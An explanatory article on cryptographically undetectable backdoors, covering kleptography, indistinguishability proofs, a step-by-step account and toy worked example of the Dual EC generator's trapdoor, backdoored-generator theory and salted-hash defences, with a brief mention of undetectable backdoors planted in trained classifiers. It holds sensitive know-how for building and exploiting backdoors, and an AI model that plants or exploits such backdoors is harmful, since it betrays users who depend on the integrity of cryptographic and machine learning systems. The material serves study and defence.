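# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors, from random number generators to machine learning models

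## Backdoors, tests and indistinguishability

A cryptographically undetectable backdoor is a hidden mechanism in software that lets the holder of a secret key control or predict what the software does. Nobody else can find it without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Cryptographers first studied these backdoors in encryption devices and random number generators. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trained model can contain one too.

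In both cryptography and machine learning, a buyer receives a finished product from a supplier who may have tampered with it, and can only test what arrived. The product may be a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. Encryption software draws its secret keys from such generators, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys.

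The product may also be a classifier, a function that takes an input such as a photograph or a loan application and returns a label. Suppliers produce classifiers with a training algorithm, which takes labelled examples, usually with some random starting values, and adjusts the model's numerical weights until its labels mostly agree with the examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The bank can easily check accuracy by running the classifier on past applications that it withheld from the firm. But these tests reveal almost nothing about how the classifier handles inputs that ordinary applicants never submit. A dishonest firm could build a classifier that passes the bank's checks but always approves an application when the last few digits of the requested amount are changed in a particular way. The firm could then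 sell applicants instructions for making that change.

### Backdoors, bugs and shared secrets

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct, known to a system's implementer but not to its end user, that compromises the security the user expects. The cryptographic sense is narrower because it requires a secret key, called the backdoor key. A cryptographic backdoor is a mechanism planted in a system that lets the holder of this key control or predict the system's behaviour. A trapdoor is secret information that makes an otherwise intractable computation easy. A backdoor key is often a trapdoor for some hard problem, which is why outsiders cannot simply compute it.

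Unlike a backdoor that requires a secret key, an ordinary bug can be exploited by anyone who finds it. From September 2006 to May 2008, Debian-based operating systems shipped a version of the encryption library OpenSSL whose random number generator drew on only 15 bits of unpredictability. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) traces the flaw to a package maintainer who removed lines of code that his debugging tools had flagged as probable errors. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 possibilities, few enough to try one by one, so anyone who noticed the flaw could recover users' secret keys. Schneier and colleagues contrast this with Dual EC, a standardised generator whose weakness only someone who knows how its constants relate to each other can exploit. They call this property control. It lets a saboteur keep criminals and rival governments from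 exploiting the weakness, even after its existence becomes public. The Debian flaw offered no control, but it would have given a deliberate saboteur excellent deniability because it looked like an honest mistake, which it apparently was.

Many deliberate backdoors also lack control. According to Thomas and Francillon, most documented real-world cases are simple and react to fixed data, such as a password written into the program. Anyone who reads the code can use that password, just as the person who planted it can. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* describes the cryptographic equivalent, in which a manufacturer fixes the seed of the generator inside a device that makes private keys. The manufacturer can then recompute every key the device will ever produce, and so can a reverse engineer who extracts the seed. Backdoors of this type are symmetric, meaning that anyone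 who finds the mechanism can use it.

Adversarial examples, a common weakness of trained classifiers, involve no key either. They are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies them. They exist even for models that nobody has tampered with, and anyone can search for them. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish them from backdoors because altering an input to exploit a backdoor requires the backdoor key. They add that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor even when the honest training algorithm guarantees a model with no adversarial examples.

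### Kleptography

The first work on hiding things inside cryptography was about hiding messages. Schneier and colleagues recount that during nuclear treaty negotiations, American officials considered using a Soviet-designed cryptosystem to produce proofs of compliance. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons and others objected that such a system might leak secrets, such as which missile silos were active. Simmons found a way to do this with the Rabin cipher. For every message and key, this cipher has two ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message, and an adversary can tell them apart. The designer of the device can therefore send one hidden bit with each message through the choice of ciphertext, without changing the official content. Simmons called such hidden channels subliminal channels.

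Simple ways to rig a device already existed, such as fixing the random number generator inside it. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung added public-key cryptography to these methods. In public-key cryptography each user has two keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that is needed to decrypt it. Young and Yung named the field kleptography in a second paper in 1997. Yung recalls in *Kleptography*, a set of retrospective slides, that they set out to investigate how cryptography, which had been used for protection for thousands of years, could be used to attack.

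Young and Yung designed an attack on the RSA cryptosystem that leaks a user's private key through the public key. An RSA user publishes a large number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who learns one of the primes can divide the modulus by it to get the other, and then compute the private key. In their design, as Schneier and colleagues summarise it, the rigged device encrypts one of the primes with the attacker's public key and places the result in the upper digits of the modulus. The victim publishes the modulus as usual, and the attacker decrypts those digits to recover the prime. To everyone else they look random, as the digits of a modulus should.

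Suppose an engineer takes the device apart and finds the attacker's public key. She can prove that someone tampered with the device, but she cannot decrypt any of the primes, because the private key was never inside. Kleptography differs in this way from a fixed seed or a built-in password, which anyone who finds it can use.

Such a backdoor is exclusive, but anyone who reads the code will see the extra encryption step. Schneier and colleagues point out that attacks of this type make no attempt to hide in the implementation, so in practice they matter mainly for closed hardware. A backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who reads all the code is harder to build, and much of the later theory is about when it is possible.

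The formal study of such attacks widened in 2014 to include symmetric encryption, where sender and receiver share one key. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) credits Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway with starting this work and with showing that randomised components of cryptographic systems are broadly vulnerable to sabotage. An algorithm that may choose among many valid outputs can hide a message in its choice. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway therefore argued that certain deterministic schemes resist sabotage, in the sense that even a saboteur with a secret trapdoor cannot tell the outputs of a rigged version from those of the trusted reference algorithm. Schneier and colleagues note that comparison with a reference algorithm is useful only if the reference itself has no backdoor, and that in several historical cases it had one.

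### Distinguishers and advantage

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable needs an exact account of what detecting would be. Cryptographers compare two random processes, here an honest one and a backdoored one, each of which produces an object: a string of bits, say, or a trained model. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives an object from one of the two processes and tries to tell which. Its advantage, in the standard definition that LibreTexts' *Indistinguishability* gives, is the gap between two probabilities. For a distinguisher D it is

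|Pr[D answers "backdoored" on a backdoored object] − Pr[D answers "backdoored" on an honest object]|.

For example, an honest generator might produce one of four symbols, A, B, C or D, each with probability 0.25, while a tampered one produces A and B with probability 0.30 each and C and D with probability 0.20 each. A distinguisher that answers "backdoored" only when it receives an A has advantage 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. One that answers "backdoored" on A or B has advantage 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. One that always answers "backdoored" has advantage 1 − 1 = 0, because it flags every honest generator as well as every tampered one.

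No distinguisher can achieve an advantage greater than 0.10 on these two generators. Cryptographers call the largest advantage any distinguisher could have, whatever its computing power, the total variation distance between the two processes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible object, which in this example is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. The best distinguisher answers "backdoored" on each object that the tampered process is more likely to produce. When the total variation distance is very small, the two processes are statistically indistinguishable, and more computing power will not help.

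Anyone can carry out the best test on four symbols, but it is usually impractical for long strings or large models. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010), a set of lecture slides, gives two reasons: computing the probability of an object under each process is often infeasible, and the boundary between the two verdicts can be too complicated to write into an algorithm. Real testers have to use weaker tests that finish in the time available. This leads to a second, weaker notion of indistinguishability, which considers only efficient distinguishers.

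An algorithm is "efficient" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of the security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the key. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs eight times as long when n doubles, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs twice as long each time n grows by one and soon becomes impractical. *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (2021) estimates that one processor cycle costs about 2⁻⁴⁸ dollars. At that rate, trying all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key at one cycle each would cost 2⁸⁰ dollars, or roughly a million billion billion dollars.

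The definition also has to allow for luck, since a distinguisher can always guess a key and has some tiny chance of being right. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, as n grows. The function 2⁻ⁿ qualifies. It starts out larger than 1/n¹⁰, but at n = 100 it is already about 10⁻³⁰, against 10⁻²⁰. Repetition does not rescue a negligible advantage. To reach a confident verdict from an advantage of ε, a tester needs on the order of 1/ε² fresh objects from the same process, and if ε is negligible that number outgrows every polynomial. (The bank, which bought one classifier, has one object.)

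Two processes are computationally indistinguishable when no polynomial-time distinguisher has more than negligible advantage in telling them apart. Such processes can still be far apart statistically. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, one per seed, among the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. A distinguisher with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and check whether a given string appears. It would recognise every output of the generator and misclassify a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so its advantage is almost 1. Yet if the generator is good, every efficient distinguisher has an advantage of almost 0. The lecture notes *Goldreich-Levin & Computational Indistinguishability* trace the impossibility of such stretching against an unlimited adversary to Claude Shannon's information theory,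 and call its possibility against efficient adversaries surprising.

### Hard problems and proof by reduction

Nobody has proved that good pseudorandom generators exist. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is a major open question in computer science. Cryptographers instead assume that certain problems are hard and base their proofs on that assumption.

The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since multiplication is quick and nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer.

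Any one-way function can be used to build a digital signature scheme. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. She uses the signing key to sign messages, and anyone can check her signatures with the verification key. Nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

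Other constructions rest on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space, consisting of all the whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors. Finding the shortest vectors of a lattice in hundreds of dimensions, or even estimating their length, appears to be very hard. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is hard for quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption.

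A reduction connects the assumption to the claim. Fischlin (2012) explains in *Black-Box Reductions and Separations in Cryptography* that a reduction turns any adversary who breaks the new scheme into one who breaks the underlying scheme. For backdoors, the adversary is the person trying to detect them, and the proof shows that a working detector would solve the problem assumed to be hard.

A supplier could promise to train a model from truly random starting values but secretly produce them with a pseudorandom generator and keep the seed. Suppose a buyer had an efficient detector that told these models from honest ones with advantage 0.1. Anyone could then test a string of unknown origin by training a model with that string as its starting values and running the detector on the model. The model would be honest if the string was random and tampered with if the string came from the generator,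 so the detector's answer would distinguish the generator's output from random bits with the same advantage of 0.1. The test would run in polynomial time because both the training and the detector do. By definition, a pseudorandom generator admits no such test, so the detector cannot exist, even if it reads every weight in the model.

This supplier has gained little, because knowing a model's starting values does not by itself give control over its answers. A real backdoor needs values that look random but contain some useful structure. Still, the argument has the same form as the later proofs, and it covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with empirical work on machine learning backdoors, where rival groups keep responding to each other with new attacks and detection methods.

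The result is conditional, because the proof no longer rules out detection if someone finds a fast algorithm for the hard problem. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n grows. For a product of one particular size, it has to be restated as a concrete bound on the advantage achievable with a given amount of computing time.

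## How the Dual EC generator could be predicted from its constants

Dual EC, short for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, is a pseudorandom generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included in a standard in 2006. It uses two constants, the points P and Q on an elliptic curve. In slides from December 2013, NIST traced both constants to the generator's designers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number d, the backdoor key, which makes it possible to predict all later output from a short stretch of output.

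### Multiplying points on a curve

In Dual EC, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs (x, y) of whole numbers that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime p, where "modulo p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. A fixed formula adds any two points on the curve to give another point on it. An extra point serves as zero. The negative of (x, y) is (x, −y), so a point and its negative share an x-coordinate.

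The multiple kP is the sum of k copies of P. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a(bP) = b(aP), and the backdoor relies on little more than this rule. Computing kP is quick even when k has 256 bits, because a computer can do it by repeated doubling and adding in about log₂ k rounds. Finding k from P and kP is the discrete logarithm problem. As Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC* explains, the work required to solve it grows exponentially on well-chosen curves. On P-256, the most widely used of the three curves that Dual EC allows, the best known methods for ordinary computers take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

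A curve has a finite number of points, n, called its order. The multiples of a point repeat after n steps, so only the remainder of k modulo n matters. The order of each curve in the standard is prime.

### The generator and its trapdoor

Dual EC keeps a secret number, the state, and takes its starting value from a random seed. Write x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A. Starting from state s₀, each round computes two things:

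- the new state, s₁ = x(s₀P)
- the output, which is x(s₁Q) without its top 16 bits

On P-256 a coordinate has 256 bits, so one round yields a block of 240 bits, or 30 bytes. The next round computes s₂ = x(s₁P) and takes its output from x(s₂Q), and later rounds work the same way. Anyone who learns a state can therefore compute every later block.

NIST's *SP 800-90A* (2012), a revision of the standard, bases the secrecy of the state on the discrete logarithm problem, on the grounds that an adversary who knows x(s₁Q) cannot determine s₁ without solving it. This is right for an ordinary outsider, but a predictor does not need s₁. The next state depends on s₁ only through the point s₁P, and the output block nearly reveals the point s₁Q, so it is enough to compute s₁P from s₁Q.

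Outsiders seem unable to do that either. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* credits Daniel Brown and Kristian Gjøsteen with a proof that the points Dual EC generates look random if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. In that problem, a distinguisher receives Q, dQ and sQ and has to tell the point dsQ from a random point. Cryptographers have studied it for decades and generally trust it. But the proof needs a Q that is random relative to P, and it does not apply to an adversary who knows a number d with P = dQ. That adversary only has to multiply:

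d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.

A designer can easily obtain such a d. She picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the inverse of e modulo n, the number for which de leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Then dQ = deP = P.

The 16 missing bits hardly get in the way. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a set of slides that the two Microsoft cryptographers presented in 2007, gave the attack in full:

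1. The attacker takes one output block and tries all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values of its missing bits.
2. For each resulting x, she checks whether x³ + ax + b has a square root modulo p. About half of the values do, and each of these lifts to a point R on the curve. One of the roughly 2¹⁵ candidates is s₁Q, up to its sign. The sign is irrelevant, since R and −R lead to the same x-coordinates.
3. She computes dR for each candidate and takes x(dR) as a possible next state s₂.
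4. She computes the next output block from each possible state and keeps the states that match what the generator actually produced.

If she stops at the first match, this takes on average about 2¹⁵ attempts to reconstruct a point and 2¹⁵ multiplications, according to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*. An ordinary computer can do that quickly.

Shumow and Ferguson tested the attack by replacing Q with a point whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output identified the state uniquely. A rough calculation, however, suggests that at least one wrong candidate should remain in about four runs out of ten. The 32 bytes contain one full block and two bytes of the next, and each of the roughly 2¹⁵ wrong candidates has a 2⁻¹⁶ chance of matching those two bytes. One more byte removes nearly all of this ambiguity, so the attack remains practical.

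### A worked example

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to follow by hand. It has 19 points including zero, and 19 is prime. Let P = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kP | (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) | (13,7) | (7,6) |

The other nine nonzero multiples are the negatives of these. For example, 19P is zero, so 11P equals −8P, which is (13, 10). The table also shows that only nine of the 17 possible x-coordinates occur on the curve, which is why about half of all values lift to a point.

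Suppose the designer picks e = 11 and publishes Q = 11P = (13, 10). Her backdoor key is d = 7, because 7 × 11 = 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. This toy generator outputs whole x-coordinates, so the attacker doesn't have to guess any missing bits.

A user starts the generator in state 4. The new state is x(4P) = 3. The output is x(3Q), and 3Q = 33P = 14P = (9, 1), so the user publishes the number 9.

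The attacker sees only the output, 9. She puts x = 9 into the curve equation, finds y² = 1, and chooses the point R = (9, 1). She then computes 7R = (10, 6), so the next state is 10. From that state she computes 10Q = 110P = 15P = (3, 16) and predicts that the next output will be 3. If she had chosen the other square root, R = (9, 16), she would have found 7R = (10, 11), which gives the same state.

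The user's generator moves from state 3 to x(3P) = 10 and outputs 3, which confirms the prediction. The attacker can keep predicting outputs for as long as the generator runs without fresh randomness. She never learns that the earlier state was 3, because recovering it from 3P would require solving a discrete logarithm, which d does not help with. The Dual EC key therefore lets her predict later outputs but not recover earlier ones.

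### From the formula to real traffic

The standard lets software mix additional input, such as the current time, into the state before each request for random bytes. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that this often disabled the backdoor in the 2006 version. The generator combined the state s₁ bit by bit with a hash of the input to get a number t, then computed the next state as x(tP). A hash function scrambles data of any length into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The key holder can compute s₁P but not s₁, so she cannot compute t even when she knows the additional input exactly. The backdoor still worked if a single request produced more than one block of output, because the generator mixed in no new input between blocks.

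A March 2007 revision added another update, s₂ = x(s₁P), at the end of every request. The key holder can compute the number s₂, so she only has to guess the input that comes afterwards. The change was officially meant to protect past output if somebody steals the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the standard could have done this more simply and efficiently by mixing in the additional input straight after the output and then updating the state. On their account, the version NIST adopted also repaired the backdoor.

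Prediction also requires some of the generator's raw output, which an attacker can get from TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A server opens each connection by sending some random bytes unencrypted, then uses further bytes from the same generator to make the secret key. In experiments in 2014, Bernstein and colleagues worked with other researchers to install constants with a known d in several TLS libraries and attack the resulting connections on a cluster of 16 processors.

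The attack time depended on how much of a block each library exposed. The C version of RSA Security's BSAFE library revealed a full 30-byte block, and the attack took under three seconds. The Java version revealed only 28 bytes, which left 32 bits to guess, and the attack took up to 64 minutes. Microsoft's library took about one to three hours. OpenSSL mixed in the time to the microsecond, a counter and a process number. The researchers repaired its Dual EC code before testing the attack, which then took up to 84 minutes when only the microseconds were unknown. Each further unknown bit doubled that time. These experiments show that anyone who held the d belonging to the official constants could have read real connections, but they do not show that anyone holds it.

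### Why the constants give nothing away

In the toy example, d exists for every nonzero Q. In a group of prime order, the multiples of any nonzero point include every point in the group, so each nonzero Q equals eP for exactly one e between 1 and n − 1. Every such e has an inverse d. The official Dual EC constants also have a d, regardless of how the NSA chose them, and an honest designer differs from a dishonest one only in not knowing it. Bernstein and colleagues describe d as a skeleton key that is mathematically guaranteed to exist.

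Suppose an honest designer and a dishonest one both take P from the published description of the curve, as the standard does. The honest designer picks Q at random from the n − 1 nonzero points. The dishonest designer picks e at random between 1 and n − 1, publishes Q = eP and keeps d. Each nonzero point corresponds to exactly one e, so her Q is also equally likely to be any of them. On the toy curve, each designer has a 1/18 chance of publishing (13, 10), and the same chance of publishing any other nonzero point.

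The total variation distance between the two processes is therefore exactly zero. An examiner with an unlimited computer could calculate d from the constants, but she could do the same in the honest case, so finding it would not show whether the designer knew it. This guarantee is stronger than the computational indistinguishability of most cryptography and the statistical undetectability that later work achieves for certain neural networks, which allows the examiner a small advantage. It applies only to the constants, because an examiner who had calculated d could easily tell the generator's output from random bits.

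Inspecting the constants therefore cannot show whether anyone holds the key to a backdoor in Dual EC. Shumow and Ferguson state in their slides that they are not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, only showing that predicting the output is as hard as solving one instance of the discrete logarithm problem, which the designer may have solved in advance. Schneier added in his 2007 essay *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that neither NIST nor anyone else could prove that nobody had the secret numbers. He also considered the generator fragile even if the designer was honest. Since all users shared the same constants, anyone who solved that one discrete logarithm could break every copy of the generator, or publish the answer so that everyone could.

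Anyone can check a claim to know d by multiplying Q by the number offered and seeing whether the result is P. There is no such check for a claim not to know d, so a designer who wants to be believed has to show how she chose Q. Designers usually do this by publishing a seed that a hash function turns into the x-coordinate of Q. A saboteur who computes Q from a secret e would have to invert the hash function to find a matching seed, and one who starts from a seed does not know the discrete logarithm of the resulting Q.

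The standard describes such a procedure for users who want their own constants, but gives no seed for the official ones. It also recommends against replacing them and, as Project Bullrun notes, bars software with other constants from certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products. The evidence about the official constants eventually came from e-mails and leaked documents.

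A published seed protects some kinds of constant less well than others. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, consider an attacker who knows a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants a standard to adopt one of them. How much work she must do depends on what the public demands before it accepts a curve. If the weakness affects one curve in a million and the public demands only a seed, she can try about a million seeds and publish one that produces a weak curve. Trying many seeds does not help with the point Q in Dual EC, because no particular points are weak and each new seed gives her a new discrete logarithm to solve.

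### Backdoored generators and public-key encryption

Dual EC is an example of a backdoored generator, which *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2015) defines as three algorithms. The first produces a secret key and a public key, which serves as the generator's constants. The second is the generator, which uses the public key to turn a state into an output and a new state. The third is the saboteur's algorithm, which uses the secret key to attack the output.

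The definition requires that anyone who has only the public key be unable to tell the outputs from random bits. Formally, no distinguisher running in time t on q outputs may have an advantage above some small δ. The definition also requires that the saboteur, using the secret key, succeed with reasonable probability at one of three tasks: distinguishing the outputs from random bits, recovering the generator's current state, or computing one output from another at a chosen position.

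Dual EC satisfies the second requirement completely and the first one poorly. Its output has a slight bias, which an outsider can detect in about 2¹⁶ steps with an advantage of about 1/100. Dropping more bits would reduce the bias, but each extra bit would double the number of candidates the key holder must try. Shumow and Ferguson proposed dropping half of the bits as a remedy. On P-256, this would leave the key holder with about 2¹²⁷ candidates.

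Dodis and colleagues show that a saboteur could avoid this choice with a better design. Some encodings turn a random point of a suitable curve into a string that looks like uniformly random bits. A generator that outputs such an encoding of the whole point sQ and takes its next state from sP has no detectable bias if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. The key holder can decode the point and multiply it by d to get the next state, without guessing any bits. A backdoored generator therefore need not have the bias that worried the first reviewers of Dual EC.

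This improved generator is built from a key encapsulation mechanism, an algorithm that takes a public key and some randomness and produces a ciphertext and a fresh session key. Only the owner of the private key can recover the session key from the ciphertext. The generator runs this algorithm with its current state as the randomness, outputs the ciphertext and uses the session key as its next state. The saboteur holds the private key, so she can recover the next state from any single output. Apart from the dropped bits, Dual EC is this construction applied to ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method.

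The construction is safe against outsiders when the ciphertext and session key together look like random strings. The proof replaces the outputs with random strings one at a time. If each replacement changes a distinguisher's chance of outputting "backdoored" by at most δ, then q replacements change it by at most qδ. An outsider's advantage in telling q outputs from random bits is therefore at most qδ.

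Dodis and colleagues also prove the converse, that every backdoored generator yields a public-key encryption scheme. Suppose Alice has published the generator's public key and kept the secret key. To send her the bit 0, Bob sends a random string. To send her a 1, he runs the generator from a random state and sends the output. Alice can tell which he sent by using the secret key, but an eavesdropper without the key cannot. Alice may sometimes be wrong, but a known technique makes errors rare by combining many transmissions. Backdoored generators therefore exist if and only if public-key encryption with random-looking ciphertexts exists.

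The equivalence helps explain why nobody has reported a backdoored generator in the wild that uses only symmetric tools such as hash functions and block ciphers. The standard's other three generators are of this type. A backdoor like Dual EC's in one of them would amount to a public-key encryption scheme hidden inside a block cipher or hash function, which would itself be a remarkable discovery. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that the three have no backdoor. Dual EC, by contrast, already used the mathematics of public-key cryptography, which made it roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

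Other generators can give a saboteur more than Dual EC does. Dodis and colleagues describe one with a secret number in its state that never changes. At each step, the generator pseudorandomly chooses either to output an encryption of this number that the saboteur can decrypt or to use the number to compute an ordinary pseudorandom block. A saboteur who sees one of the encryptions learns the number and can compute any of the ordinary blocks, past or future. Given one random output, she can find another with probability of about one quarter. Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues (2016), in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators*, went further and constructed generators in which a single output lets the saboteur recover the initial state and so compute every output.

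### Processing the output

Users who have to run a generator they do not trust might try to protect themselves by transforming its output before use, most obviously by hashing each block. Hashing would have stopped the attack on Dual EC that Shumow and Ferguson described, because that attack begins by lifting an output to a point on the curve, and nobody can do that with a hash of the output. Dodis and colleagues ask whether hashing would also stop a saboteur who expected users to do it.

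Transforming the generator's output does not stop a saboteur who knows the transformation f before she designs the generator. She can defeat any f whose output looks random, including an ideal hash function and one that discards most of the bits. Her generator keeps a secret state s and an encryption c of s under her own public key. To produce its first output, it generates candidate blocks r until the first bit of f(r) equals the first bit of c, which takes two tries on average. The second output carries the second bit of c in the same way, and so on. Once the outputs have carried all of c, the generator continues from s. The saboteur reads c from the first bits of the transformed outputs, decrypts it to get s, and predicts the rest. Everyone else sees bits that look random, because a good ciphertext looks random. This is a subliminal channel of the type that Simmons discovered, and f cannot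 close it because the generator can compute f too.

The result changes if the user adds a salt, a random string that nobody chose until after the saboteur had fixed the design. The user hashes each block together with the salt. The generator can no longer compute what the transformed output will look like, so it cannot select blocks to carry a message. Dodis and colleagues prove that this works even if the saboteur learns the salt later and still has her secret key. They model the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that gives an independent random answer to every new input. For q outputs of n bits and a salt of k bits, the saboteur's advantage is then at most

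δ + q²/2ⁿ + g/2ᵏ + q·a·√(δ + 1/2ⁿ),

where g and a are the numbers of hash computations that the generator and the saboteur make.

The terms of this bound cover three ways the salted hash could fail. The first two limit the chance that the generator repeats a block, and so repeats a hash. The third limits the chance that the generator guesses the salt. The last is the chance that the saboteur guesses a complete raw block, which she could hash with the salt and compare with what she sees.

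The saboteur's secret key might tell her which blocks to expect, so this last chance needs its own bound. The proof starts from the probability that two runs of the generator from independent seeds produce the same block. An outsider can test for such matches by running the generator herself, so if they were noticeably more common than with random strings, she could distinguish the output from random. The probability of a match is therefore at most δ + 1/2ⁿ. If the saboteur's best guess is right with probability m, two independent runs both produce that block with probability m². So m² is at most δ + 1/2ⁿ, which gives the square root in the bound.

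The square root makes the guarantee weak unless δ is extremely small. Dual EC has a δ of about 1/100, so the root is about 0.1, and with one output and ten hash computations the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Salted hashing may well protect Dual EC in practice, since the argument depends on how rarely blocks repeat and not on the bias, but showing that would take a separate estimate for Dual EC. Dodis and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem without the random oracle, but it requires a strong assumption about the hash function.

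Adding a salt to a reversible transformation does not help. If the user encrypts each block with a block cipher and the saboteur later learns the key, she can decrypt the blocks and proceed as before.

Users could also keep the random string secret permanently, but some natural transformations fail even then. If a user combines every block with the same secret string by exclusive or, the bitwise operation that gives 1 where two bits differ, then combining two successive outputs the same way cancels the string. The generator can therefore still pass a message by hiding it in the relation between successive blocks. Multiplying every block by a secret number can fail similarly, because dividing one output by another cancels the number. A pseudorandom function with a secret key, whose values look random to anyone without the key, does work. But a user who has a trustworthy one can generate random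 bits with it directly and does not need the suspect generator.

Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023), in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs*, study a more general approach that jointly transforms the outputs of several generators, each of which may have a backdoor. Like the salted hash, it is meant to make backdoors useless even if no one knows which generators have them.

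## What the tests of Dual EC showed and how the backdoor came to light

Cryptographers measured Dual EC's output, laboratories certified products that contained it, and a few reviewers studied its design. Only the reviewers noticed that it could hide a backdoor, and they could not determine whether anyone held the key.

### Output tests, validation and design review

Statistical testers compare a generator's output with truly random bits. They may run a fixed, general-purpose suite of tests, such as counting ones and zeros or measuring runs of equal bits, or write a test for one particular generator using what they know of its formula. Either way, they learn how well an outsider can tell the output from random bits, but little about whether someone with secret information can predict it. Suppose a manufacturer encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher and sells the results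 as random bits. An outsider will find nothing wrong with them, but the manufacturer can use the cipher key to compute every bit in advance.

This argument holds exactly for Dual EC. The constants have the same distribution whether or not the designer kept d, and the output depends only on the constants and the seed. So no test of the output, however long it runs, can do better than guessing at whether the designer kept d.

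To validate a product, a laboratory confirms that it computes what the standard prescribes, typically by feeding it known inputs and comparing the results with the correct answers, called test vectors. Since certification required the official points, a product could pass only by reproducing the official generator, along with any backdoor in its constants. Bernstein and colleagues count dozens of commercial libraries on NIST's validation list, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* mentions hundreds of certified implementations.

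A certificate did not even guarantee that Dual EC worked. The validated version of OpenSSL consistently failed its self-test when configured to use Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues infer that probably nobody ever used the generator in that library, or that users repaired it without reporting the bug.

Reviewers of a design start from the specification. They can ask whether a proof supports it and where its constants come from. Reviewers eventually found the backdoor by asking about the constants, but the first flaw they published was a different one.

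### The bias in the output

Because Dual EC drops 16 bits, 2¹⁶ possible x-coordinates end in any given output block on P-256. About half of them are on the curve, each with two points, so a block corresponds to 65,536 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 256. The generator picks its points more or less at random, so a block with more points is slightly more likely to be produced.

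Schoenmakers and Sidorenko turned this into a test in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* (2006). The test counts the curve points that could have produced a block, which takes about 2¹⁶ steps, and attributes the block to Dual EC if the count exceeds 65,536. In 1,320,000 blocks from the generator, the average count was 65,537.0, one more than for random strings.

Mui, Tang and Walsh (2025), in *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*, a course project at MIT, explain the extra point. Dual EC generates each block from a point on the curve, so at least that point must match the block, while the number of other matching points depends on chance. More formally, choosing blocks in proportion to their number of points raises the average number of points by the variance divided by the mean, which is 256²/65,536 = 1.

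One extra point in 65,536 is hard to detect from a single block. The count exceeds the threshold for 50.16% of Dual EC blocks and about 50% of random ones, so the test's advantage is about 0.0016. Brown and Gjøsteen's *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* estimates the total variation distance for one block at 1/641, also about 0.0016, so no test of a single block can do better.

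The test distinguishes Dual EC from random output better when it has more blocks to analyse. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko averaged the count over 4,000 blocks. They calculate that the test should then flag 59.8% of Dual EC samples and 50% of random ones, an advantage of nearly 0.1. The figure of 1/100 that Dodis and colleagues use corresponds to about 40 blocks. Analysing 4,000 blocks took two and a half hours on an ordinary computer. Mui and colleagues estimate that a confident verdict needs about a million blocks, which would have taken one machine 26 days at that speed.

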